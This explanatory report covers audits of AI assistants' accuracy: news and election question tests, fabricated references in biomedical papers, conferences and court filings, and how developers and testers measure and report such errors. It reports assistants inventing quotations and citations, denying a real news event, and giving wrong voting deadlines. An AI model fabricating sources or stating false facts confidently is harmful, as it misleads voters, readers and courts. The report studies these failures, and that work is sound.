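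The assistants also fabricated quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere, one attributed to a union and one to the city council. It also changed the wording of a third quotation, from a union leader, from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

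The assistants did worst on complicated or fast-moving stories. 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Old sources caused some of the errors. For example, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

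Of 3,113 questions, including the local ones, the assistants declined to answer only 17 (0.5%). NewsGuard recorded no refusals in its August 2025 round.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the organisers had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. The first test also used paid versions of some products. The products may have improved, but the comparison can't show by how much.

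### Answering without a search

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, ChatGPT began its answer with "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) uses the case to explain how a product with web search can deny a major news event.

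Most products use the wording and context of a question to decide whether a search is worth the time and computing power. If ChatGPT didn't search, it had to rely on training data that ended in September 2024.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the models' training data was old. To test this explanation, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training cutoff alone can't explain the first answer.

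The comparison supports the idea that ChatGPT's decision about searching made the difference, but it rests on two answers given two days apart. By 5 January, far more had been published about the raid, and OpenAI could have changed the product's settings. To measure how often ChatGPT skips a necessary search, a tester would need to ask many times on the same day and record whether it searched each time.

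Perplexity also denied the event. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computing power to it, so the answer may have relied on old information. The answer stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which Columbia Journalism Review calls technically accurate because of the date. But the answer also said that no such invasion had taken place and suggested that reports of one came from misinformation.

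The Tow Center regards an outdated answer as a product defect, because companies advertise web search as a way to keep answers current. *Wired* put more responsibility on users, saying they should remember that a chatbot may be out of date. But users can't easily follow that advice without knowing whether the product has searched the web.

### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, because asking a question once can't show whether an assistant would give the same answer the next day. The questions included whether voters need identification and how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. If it missed no days, Full Fact collected about 7,700 answers.

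The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported that the chatbots usually answered correctly and avoided repeating well-established falsehoods. Its article describes several kinds of error but gives no overall error rate.

Some answers changed from day to day. Full Fact asked chatbots when England had last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several chatbots gave that answer on some days and 2022 on others.

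Other answers were out of date. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, the rate before it rose to £9.95 in June 2025.

On 4 August, Gemini also gave an incorrect figure of 12,210 for small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who had arrived on 1 August. A check that only searched a source for 12,210 might have classed the figure as invented.

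Daily repetition makes occasional errors much easier to detect. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on 10% of days, a one-day test will miss the error nine times out of ten. If the days are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 70 days is

1 − 0.9⁷⁰,

or more than 99.9%. Even an error that occurs on only 1% of days has about an even chance of appearing.

The pattern of errors can also suggest a cause. If DeepSeek named Starmer every day from July to September, it was probably relying on old training data or old web pages. If it did so only on 15 September, it may have skipped a search or misread a result. TRT Haber reports only one answer, which fits either explanation.

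Large numbers of answers also make it easy to find striking mistakes. Five chatbots that were wrong only once in every 1,000 answers would still make about eight errors in ten weeks, so examples should appear with the daily error rate. Full Fact tests only 22 questions, however often it repeats them, so the results might not hold for other subjects.

### Two very different rates for election questions

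Several organisations tested chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

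IFPG used real voters' questions about candidates, policies, likely winners and voting rules. It tested Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

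Forum AI tested eight models and also found more errors on questions about how to vote than on questions about candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Claude confused Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent.

*Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger study that Forum AI had published in May. The study covers many news topics and gives more detail about the method.

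| | IFPG, October 2026 | Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Forum AI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Seven | Eight | Four |
| Questions | Number not reported | Number not reported | 3,136 on all topics |
| Error counted | A clear factual error | Any factual error | Any verifiable factual error |
| Graded by | Not reported | Not reported | Judge models |
| Answers with an error | 5.1% | Almost 40% | 30% overall, 36% on elections |

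One likely cause of the gap is that the studies defined errors differently. In its May study, Forum AI counted any wrong date, number, attribution or policy detail as an error, including share prices that were off by a few dollars. IFPG counted clear errors separately from misleading claims. Its rate was 5.1% for clear errors alone and 10.9% for both combined.

Longer answers could also be much more likely to contain an error, just as longer reference lists are more likely to contain a fabrication. If each factual claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 6% of answers with three claims would contain an error, compared with about 40% of answers with 25 claims.

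An audit's average error rate also depends on which chatbots it tests. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in IFPG's test. If each product answered the same number of questions, these two had an average error rate of about 13%, while the other five averaged less than 2%. In Forum AI's May study, the error rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok, which IFPG didn't test.

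Grading errors may account for some of the difference. Forum AI describes the answers in its May study as "expert-judged", but judge models graded them. The company had adjusted these models until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If such a model wrongly flagged 14% of sound answers and missed 14% of faulty ones, a true error rate of 5% would appear as about 18%. Errors on this scale could not explain the whole difference.

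The published accounts don't give enough detail to work out how much each cause contributes. The Argentine news site Infobae points out that AFP didn't report how many questions Forum AI asked in the autumn, which eight models it tested or how it scored the answers. NPR's article also omits the number of questions in IFPG's test and who graded the answers. Anthropic asked to review the data behind Forum AI's May study, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

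An audit can report an even higher rate if it combines different kinds of fault. Forum AI also reported in May that 90% of answers about elections were flawed. That figure includes the 36% with a factual error, as well as answers that had a partisan slant or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

Other election audits also assessed completeness. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots' answers were largely accurate but often incomplete, because they didn't direct voters to official sources. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) uses four measures, the first of which is whether answers are clear, complete and up to date. An answer that gives the right registration deadline but omits the identification a voter needs could pass IFPG's test for clear errors and still fail ISD's first measure.

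### Tracing a count of missing pages

In August 2026, news outlets reported that four paid chatbots had cited 419 links, 104 of which led to pages that didn't exist. The figures come from a study by Just Facts, an American research institute, whose president, James Agresti, describes it in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, on the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, credits the story to Fox News and doesn't name the researchers.

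Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice political questions designed to draw out false beliefs common on the left or the right. It used new accounts to put them to ChatGPT Plus 5.5, Gemini Pro 3.1, SuperGrok 4.3 and Claude Pro Opus 4.7, and asked each assistant for the web addresses of its sources.

Of the 104 missing pages, 86 had left no trace in the Internet Archive or on Google, a detail included in the original account but not in the shorter version. The other 18 links were presumably stale, pointing to pages that had once existed. At most about 21% of the 419 links were therefore fabricated, not the 25% that the figure of 104 might suggest. The true share could be lower, because neither the archive nor Google has a record of every page.

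Even 21% is well above the 3% to 13% that Rao and colleagues found with automated link checks. One reason may be that Just Facts uploaded all 100 questions in a spreadsheet, which Gemini and Grok had trouble handling. Gemini at first answered questions that weren't in the file and later responded that it couldn't read the file. A chatbot given 100 questions at once may also search for only some of them and write web addresses for the rest from memory, although the study doesn't test this.

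Just Facts also found faults in many of the working links: 77 pages didn't answer the question, 18 were unrelated, 15 contradicted the chatbot's answer and 13 were "demonstrably false". That left 192 valid sources, or 46%. The share was highest for ChatGPT, at 57%, and lowest for Grok, at 32%.

These judgements are harder to verify than the missing pages. Anyone can try to open a link, but deciding whether a source is false depends on the answer key, which Just Facts wrote itself. As precautions, it fixed its method in advance, after comments from three outside academics, and published its questions and classifications. But many of the questions came from its own website, and two chatbots mentioned Just Facts in the reasoning text they displayed, so they may have found the answer key. That would raise their accuracy scores but wouldn't explain the missing pages.

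### Whether tests through an interface represent the product

Companies often object that auditors tested a model through its programming interface (API) instead of the product that people use. The objection goes back at least to 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects and Proof News had more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judge five models' answers to 26 questions about voting. The raters judged more than half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the public wouldn't use the developer model for such questions, and Google noted that the test hadn't used the Gemini app, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*.

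OpenAI and Google made similar objections to an earlier Full Fact study. In February 2026, Full Fact began using APIs to ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about online claims just before it published its fact-checks, and again afterwards. It reported 39 major errors in the first five months. Most concerned images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane that several models accepted as real.

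The 39 errors can't be turned into a rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. The figure counts entries in a list, and one entry can cover several wrong answers. For example, three Gemini models and ChatGPT all misdated the same video of a march, and the list counts this as one entry. In total, the list records more than 60 wrong answers.

OpenAI replied that the API didn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. The second point matters because a model can't examine a picture in a post it can't open, but it should still report that it couldn't open the post instead of calling the picture real.

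Google complained that the study had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers. But at least nine of the 39 entries involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, so outdated models can't explain every error. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company tried them again. Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online.

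Before the midterms, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated a false allegation against a Texas Senate candidate. By the time AFP asked about it, fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, and the tools cited them.

The companies' objection has some merit, because a product can include safeguards that the API lacks. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic was preparing to direct people who asked Claude about elections to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide, and a test through the API could have missed this feature. But a product can also do worse than the API. A product may answer without searching, as in the Maduro case, whereas some APIs let a researcher require a search every time.

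An API lets auditors send thousands of identical prompts, save every answer and choose a particular model, while Full Fact couldn't tell which version people were using in the apps. The EBU's results show that serious errors also occur when auditors use the products themselves.

Anthropic raised the same objection to IFPG's election audit, which used an API for part of its research. A spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards might not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the web version in a separate internal test and found similar results.

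This comparison is the right kind of evidence, but NPR's article gives no figures from it, and similar error totals can hide differences in which answers were wrong. Suppose IFPG asked 200 questions both ways and found 30 wrong answers each time. If the same 30 questions caused the errors, the API would be a good substitute for the product. If only ten questions were the same, the API would still give the right overall error rate, but it would miss 20 of the 30 errors that people using the website would see. The comparison also covered only Claude, so it can't show whether an API test would represent ChatGPT or Gemini equally well.

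## Fabricated references found in published papers and court filings

Counts of fabricated references in published papers and court filings include only those that people failed to catch. An author may delete a false reference before submitting a paper, or a reviewer or editor may catch it later. The counts have risen steeply since 2024, but they differ widely and are weak evidence of how often any particular model fabricates references. Asking the model for references measures that rate, but not how many of the invented references end up in papers or filings.

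### Biomedical papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues. They examined 2.47 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) instead describes the checked references as those with a PubMed identifier or a DOI.

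CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review identified fabricated references. A program retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, the program filtered out false alarms and then searched four databases. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the databases listed it. If the work existed under another identifier, the team recorded an error instead, which corresponds to a corrupted citation.

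The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports also mention a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rather than the share of papers containing them. That number went from about 4 in 2023 to 51 at the end of 2025 and 57 in early 2026.

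Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference. But reviews usually cite more works, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

The total is probably too low. The program's precision was 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged were fabricated, but the team didn't measure how many fabrications it missed. The count also left out 28.5 million references, mostly because they had no identifier, and invented works are more likely than real ones to have none.

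### An estimate based on unmatched references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a total without deciding which individual references were fabricated. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some real works always fail such a search, so the researchers used the failure rate before late 2022 as a baseline. In essence,

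estimated fabrication rate = share of titles unmatched now − share unmatched before late 2022.

The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint collections: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
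| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random tenth of recent papers.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative. One reason to agree is that they counted a title as real if several papers on Google Scholar cited it, even if it was a fabricated work that had spread from paper to paper. They found a growing number of such works.

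However, the method counts any increase in ordinary search failures as fabrication. For example, if authors now cite more reports that the databases don't cover, the estimate will rise even if nobody invents anything. Delays in listing recent works could also inflate it, although searching Google Scholar should reduce this problem.

### Conference papers and a sample from large publishers

Xu and colleagues confirmed by hand 739 invalid references in 604 of 56,381 papers (1.07%) presented at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Not all of the 604 papers contained fabrications: 486 cited a work that nobody could trace, while the invalid references in the other 118 were all to real works but had wrong details.

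Many of these errors have nothing to do with AI. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, and the researchers found the same mistake in the text produced by a "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website. Some untraceable references also predate chatbots. A 2022 security paper cited a study that the listed conference had never published, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of that year.

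The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier average of 0.89%, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference, instead of about 235. The increase therefore accounts for only about 105 of the 604 papers.

Fabricated references increased much more sharply at conferences on language processing. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe used a program to list suspicious references in more than 17,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, then checked those references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* gives their totals as 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

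Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, looked beyond computing and medicine. Their team at *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks, to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that apparently does not exist and 22 cited only real works. They could not decide about the other 13.

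If the same share held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The journalists checked only the top 100, so they probably missed some. But they had no comparison with earlier years, so they can't tell how many of the 65 would have contained one without AI.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Documents | What counts | Correction for older errors | Recent rate |
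|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | Work with an identifier, absent from four databases | None; the data start in 2023 | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Preprints and biomedical papers | Increase in unmatched titles | Subtracted | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | Untraceable work or wrong details, confirmed by hand | None | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
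| *HalluCitation Matters* | Language-processing conferences | Suspicious reference, confirmed by hand | None | 2.6% of papers, 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | Apparently non-existent work, confirmed by hand | None | At least 1.6% of publications, 2025 |

Two of the studies can be compared directly because both cover PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Based on the average number of references per paper, about 0.013% of the references checked in Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* study were fabricated at the end of 2025, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

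The references that Topaz and colleagues didn't check could explain most of this gap. Those references made up 23% of the total, so if a little over 1% of them were fabricated, the overall rate would also be 0.27%. Checking a sample by hand would test this. If few turned out to be fabricated, much of Zhao and colleagues' increase would need another explanation.

The baseline matters most for Xu and colleagues, whose average rate for 2020 to 2024 was 55% of their 2025 rate. In the *Lancet* audit, the 2023 rate was 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 7% of the rate in early 2026. Even if every 2023 case was a human error or a false alarm, errors at that rate would explain little of the later total.

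### How much checking removes

Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. One journal editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Publishers therefore seem to catch a large share of fake references before publication.

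Zhao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. They found that 85.3% of these references remained. The comparison excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it can't show how many fabricated references editors kept out by rejecting papers. Some of the unmatched references probably cited real works missing from the databases, so authors had no reason to remove them.

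Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly either. Topaz began his research after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper added a fake citation, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. The citation passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it, so a count of published fabrications would not include it.

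Corrections after publication are rare. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

### Court decisions

Lawyers have a stronger reason than peer reviewers to check references, because finding a false one can discredit the other side. Written decisions that discuss false citations leave a public record. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects these decisions in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, it listed 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

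Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material and the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

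Each entry is one decision, so *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, counts once, although the lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Not every entry involves a penalty. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI counted 116 with a professional sanction.

The database can't give a fabrication rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also misses fabrications that no one noticed or that no court discussed. If 2,000 filings a year contained a fabricated case, courts or opponents noticed half of them, and judges discussed half of those, the database would gain 500 entries a year. If courts and opponents then caught all 2,000 by checking every citation, and judges still discussed half, it would gain 1,000 a year, although the number of faulty filings hadn't changed.

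The total can also obscure a change in the trend. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 in late December 2025, so it grew by about 740 in the 20 weeks to mid-May and by 729 in the next 21. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

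The database can grow even as its count of recent decisions falls, because people add old decisions as well as new ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes the database as crowd-sourced, so recent decisions may also take time to appear. Part of the fall could disappear as people report more of them.

### From documents back to models

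None of these counts can be used to rank models. The database names a tool in only 117 of its 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but the difference may be because more lawyers use ChatGPT. The audits of papers don't identify the model.

The link between a published rate and a model's own rate can be written as

published rate = *u* × *f* × *s* + *h*,

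where *u* is the share of references that authors take from a model, *f* is the share of those that the model fabricated, *s* is the share of fabrications that survive every check, and *h* is the rate of untraceable references from other causes. If authors take 10% of their references from a model that fabricates 10%, and a quarter of the fabrications survive, the published rate is 0.25% plus *h*. It is the same if authors take 2% from a model that fabricates 25% and half survive. A published rate therefore can't confirm or contradict the much higher rates in experiments.

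Human error belongs to *h*, but paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are harder to classify. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern they consider typical of paper mills. A mill may invent references by hand or with a model, so evidence of a mill doesn't rule out AI.

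The timing supports a role for AI. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher estimated fabrication rates, with a correlation of 0.44. These findings and confirmed cases like Topaz's own make it likely that AI caused much of the rise, but its exact share is unknown because paper mills and changes in what databases list could have contributed over the same years.

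The timing is even weaker evidence about which AI tools were responsible. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate stayed flat through 2023 and rose from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues link this timing to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, but a 200-day delay after ChatGPT's release would put the rise in June 2023, a year too early. Zhao and colleagues also date the steepest rise to mid-2024 in preprints, which don't have this delay. They suggest that AI search and research agents were responsible. Xu and colleagues, who found no rise until 2025, attribute it to agents that write whole sections of papers. Neither team knows which tools the authors used.

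A rising count also doesn't mean that models fabricate more often. If the share of references that authors took from models rose from 1% to 10%, while the models' fabrication rate fell from 30% to 10%, the fabricated share of all references before checking would still rise from 0.3% to 1%.

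## How to design and report such a test

Developers are better placed than anyone to measure how often their models fabricate, because they know which model produced each answer, can see whether it searched, and can draw on real conversations. They publish some of their tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models, but leave out details that readers need to judge the results.

### What developers publish

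OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI counts how many answers contain any error and how many repeat the flagged error. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

OpenAI warns that error rates on conversations users have flagged for errors will be much higher than in ordinary use. Testing on flagged conversations could also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each make errors in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only 50 of those errors occur in the same conversations. If users flag all 100 of the older model's errors and the developer tests both models on those conversations, the older model could fail on 100 and the newer one on 50, although they are equally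 accurate across the full 1,000.

The text doesn't state how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol, how many there were in total, how often the grader made mistakes or whether the models could search. Users also flag only the errors they notice, and a convincing invented reference is easy to miss.

In another test in the card, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the final message acknowledges this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. The text gives only this ratio, which could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent such behaviour, so ChatGPT may do better.

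According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.2, on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web access to check for errors.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes this as a drop of 30% to 40%, but the size of the drop depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer, and on which model is the baseline. Compared with GPT-5.1, the error rate fell by 47% per claim and 34% per answer. GPT-5 had done better than GPT-5.1, so the drop from GPT-5 was smaller, at 27% per claim and 21% per answer.

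With browsing, 5.8% of answers contained errors, compared with 10.9% without it, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Browsing makes a much larger difference on questions about recent news, probably because many ordinary questions don't depend on recent facts.

Anthropic publishes several measures of hallucination and honesty instead of a single rate, covering factual errors, false claims about files or tools, and acceptance of false premises. Another, MASK, tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. A model can pass MASK by consistently giving the same false answer, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy.

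*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 card, gave wrong answers to 12.1% of a set of multilingual factual questions, the lowest share of any model compared. But it answered "unsure" to 55.2%, so it got about 33% right, and about 27% of the answers it did give were wrong. It also rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made the false-premise test harder, so these two scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards.

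Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions from memory, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

On FACTS, Google DeepMind's suite of four factuality tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on closed-book questions and 83.8% on questions that require search. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how much search helps.

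Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across the four tests, 68.8%, but it did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the test that checks whether an answer is faithful to a document in the prompt. Of the four, this test is the closest to checking whether sources support claims. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

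None of these figures measures how often a model invents citations. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA comes closer, because on its main measure any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But work must also meet every other requirement to pass, so the pass rate doesn't show how often either model invented a citation.

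### What a report has to state

A tester should first decide what the test is meant to measure. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, also starts with this step. The test report should give enough detail for others to repeat the test and check the grading.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model, product, subscription and reasoning setting | One product name can cover several models, and each can behave differently at different settings |
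| Date and time of every request | ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro within hours of the event and confirmed it two days later |
| Country and language | A search may return different pages in another country or language |
| Whether search was available, and whether the model used it for each answer | A model that skips the search has only its training data |
| Full prompts, including any system prompt | A demand for exactly ten references leaves the model no acceptable way to abstain |
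| Number of runs per question | A single run can miss an error that occurs only on some days |
| Unit of counting | The same answers can have a fabrication rate of 2% per reference and 10% per answer |
| Treatment of abstentions | A model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions |
| Error rates of the verifier and the judge | Naser's data gave a rate of 41.7% or 17.4%, depending on the verifier's cut-off |
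| Where to find the saved answers and cited pages | Pages change or disappear, and nobody can then recheck the grading |

Several of these items also appear in the CHART statement (2025), a guideline for reporting studies of chatbots' health advice. Researchers who follow it state how they accessed the chatbot, and when and where they sent their queries.

Dates matter even in a short test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A tester who used one of their apps throughout that period might have tested two models without noticing.

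Testers can't always control whether a model searches. TecAdmin reports that the API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries to force the model to use a tool, so a tester can offer it a search tool but has to check the log to see whether it searched. Consumer apps don't always show whether a model searched. When they don't, the tester should record "unknown" instead of assuming that an answer with links came from a search.

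Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Testers therefore can't use it to reduce the variation and have to measure that variation by repeating each question. They should also report how they combine the runs. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its average accuracy would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62.

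Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* gives scores for single attempts, averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks. It takes most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies' own reports. Such a table can mix results from different settings and methods, so it should list the source and settings beside each figure.

Exclusions can also change a comparison. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Claude Fable 5.2's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. If Fable had averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, counting the other nine as zero would have lowered its score to 46%. A report on a citation test should include the number of answers missing because of refusals, time limits or formatting errors, and what the rate would be if they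 counted as failures.

Human graders need written criteria. For questions about news, the EBU's toolkit is a starting point because it describes what a good answer looks like and gives examples of common failures. At least two people should grade the same sample without seeing each other's labels, the judge model's labels or the name of the assistant. The report can then state how closely the graders agreed with each other and with the judge model.

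The tester should open every cited link and save the page on the day the assistant answers. A tester who waits weeks can't tell whether a dead link was already dead when the assistant cited it. The tester should also save the assistant's search queries and results.

Publishing the questions lets others repeat the test, but the questions and answers may then enter the training data of later models. A tester who plans another round can publish the old questions and write new ones.

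### Margins of error

Most margin-of-error formulas assume independent observations, but fabricated references tend to cluster in the same answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends correcting for such clusters and found that the correction can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

The correction depends on the within-answer correlation ρ, which measures how much more alike two references from the same answer are than two references from different answers. If each answer lists *m* references, the design effect is

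design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With *N* references in total and a measured fabrication rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × design effect / N).

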